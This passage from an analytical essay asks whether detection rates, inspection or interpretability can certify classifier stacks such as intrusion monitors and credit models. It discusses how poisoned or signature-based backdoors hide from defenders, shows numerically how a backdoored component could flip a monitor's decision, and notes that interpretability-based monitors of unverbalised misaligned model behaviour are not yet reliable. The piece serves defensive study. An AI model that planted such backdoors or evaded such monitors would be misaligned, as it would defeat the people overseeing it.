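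*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker with less control over training can hide less. Suppose the rule for recognising triggers can affect training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the training procedure can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If nobody can learn the rule efficiently, the attacker can't install it this way.

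Kaneko confirmed this with four language models. When the secret was the position of a feature in the input, installing the backdoor and recovering its rule became possible at the same point. When recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

Even with Kaneko's result, a high detection rate doesn't certify sound internal behaviour, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor fire has none. The result helps most after an incident, when the defender wants to block all the triggers, not only those already seen.

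### Protection without detection

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't require anyone to find the backdoor. The client could demand proof that the company ran the training procedure correctly, and supply the random numbers used in training itself. This makes training require more computation, and it only works if the client knows which procedure it wants. Training the finished model a little further may not help, since they show that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the hidden signal, but the client has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

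A linear meta-learner also gives partial protection. If only one component has a backdoor and the attacker's changes don't affect the other scores, that component can change z by at most its weight times the range of its score. In the original monitor, where z = −4 + 3a + 3b + 2c, the flagged case had a z of 1.6. A backdoor in C could lower C's score from 0.1 to 0, which would reduce z only to 1.4 and leave the flag in place, but a backdoor in A could lower A's score from 0.9 to 0, which would reduce z to −1.1 and remove the flag. A bank that buys some of its scores from suppliers could therefore cap the weights of those scores so that no single supplier can reverse a clear decision. The cap would not protect the bank against a company that trained the whole stack.

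### When a sound rule stops working

Suppose an auditor has somehow established that the behaviour stack works as intended and flags connections that probe many ports. If the company using it then installs a security scanner that probes all its machines every night, the stack will raise false alarms each time, even though its rule is unchanged and still about behaviour. An attacker might also learn to probe one port an hour, which looks much like ordinary traffic.

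So the third premise is false unless we specify which conditions have to stay the same. Engineers had already met this problem in ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a program's reliability depends on where it runs; the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they couldn't use a test in one environment to predict reliability in another.

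A certificate of soundness would have to list its conditions and lapse when one of them changed. For the network monitor, these would include the software on the network, the inputs available and the methods attackers use, though it is hard to check whether those methods have changed.

### When the rate is all that matters

People who rely on detection rates can reply that they don't need the second and third premises. If the cases a stack classifies in deployment come from the same source as the test cases, a stack that detected 99% of attacks in the test will detect about 99% in deployment, whatever features it relies on. The timestamp stack would work well for labelling the remaining recordings in its own dataset.

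I think this reply is correct for a good deal of routine work.

A high detection rate in testing reliably predicts performance in use if the mix of cases stays the same, nobody with an interest in the outcome chooses the inputs, and the test was large enough to measure the failure rate people can tolerate. Intrusion detection rarely meets these conditions, because attackers choose their own inputs.

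Even where nothing changes, some applications demand a lower failure rate than any test can establish. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much a failure-free test should reassure an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Being 99% confident of one failure-free year takes 99 failure-free years of testing. A requirement often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to give even a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

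The same reasoning applies roughly to cases. If the monitor caught all 300 attacks in a test, there is about an even chance that it will catch all of the next 300. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 29,700 attacks without a miss. A classifier can process that many in minutes, but independent, correctly labelled attacks are much harder for the developer to get.

Fixing each failure as it appears also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rare and slow to find.

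A team's good track record helps less than one might expect. If all n of its earlier products met the required standard, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes, that is 92%, and the estimate holds only if the new project resembles the old ones. Combining a track record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it still falls far short of what the most critical systems require.

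A detection rate can therefore support a modest claim about a stable setting, such as "this stack misses fewer than 1% of attacks like these". If a single miss would be catastrophic, the developer needs other evidence.

### Whether looking inside can certify a stack

Inspection can establish some narrow claims without a test. If a linear meta-learner receives only the scores of A, B and C, its weights fully describe the second level of the stack. If no component receives the timestamp, none can read it directly. But the kidney network received no clock input and still contained information about the time of day, so removing an input doesn't prove that a model can't reconstruct it.

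Broader claims require a complete account of what the components have learned, and some researchers who tried to produce such accounts for large neural networks have lowered their aims. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now prioritises work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

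Such tools matter for the same reasons Lindsey gives for the change. Anthropic and others worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can provide evidence of a particular problem or help explain an incident, but they can't establish that no problems remain.

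Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is less cautious, arguing in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of the confusion to weak tools and fixable flaws in older networks. Cammarata found that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in an image network with ordinary design improvements.

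Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, audits of neural networks should become much easier. But an auditor who knows what each neuron responds to may still be unable to predict what the whole network will do with every input. An auditor could understand 99% of the neurons and miss a backdoor that depends on the rest.

Even a mathematical proof has a gap of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may not match the real world. A proof that the monitor flags every connection that probes more than 50 ports would not show whether next year's attackers will probe that many. Goldwasser and colleagues found that, for some models, even a complete copy of the weights isn't enough to find a backdoor efficiently. The impossibility theorems for attribution also rule out some inferences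 about a model's behaviour, even when the attributions are exact.

An inspection can still be much stronger evidence than a detection rate. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, the stricter rule for judging the language model's audits would have passed 75% of the clean models and at most 6% of the flawed ones. Passing such an audit multiplies the odds that a model is sound by at least 0.75/0.06, or 12.5, which raises a 50% probability to about 93%. A test score that sound and unsound stacks are equally likely to achieve leaves the odds unchanged. The 12.5 applies only to flaws like those Liu and Yang planted, and it comes from a rule chosen after seeing the results. It is still an estimate of how often the inspection itself goes wrong, and any certificate based on interpretability would need one.

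### What regulators ask for

Official American and European rules for credit scoring call for more than accuracy, but as of December 2026 neither set obliges lenders to provide anything beyond accuracy.

On April 17, 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it allows a bank's practices to vary with its size and the risks of its models. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models. It therefore covers a stack of credit classifiers.

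According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators want validation, continued monitoring, independent challenge, oversight of outside suppliers, and documentation throughout a model's life. Independent challenge could include the edits and retraining that expose a shortcut, and oversight of suppliers is relevant to backdoors. But these are recommendations, and RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

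The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply to credit scoring. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them for several uses of AI, including credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

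From then on, providers will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirements include, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect tampering with training data or pre-trained components. When an outside company trains a component, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems are a reason to put more effort into prevention, for instance by supplying the random numbers for training, than into searching the finished model.
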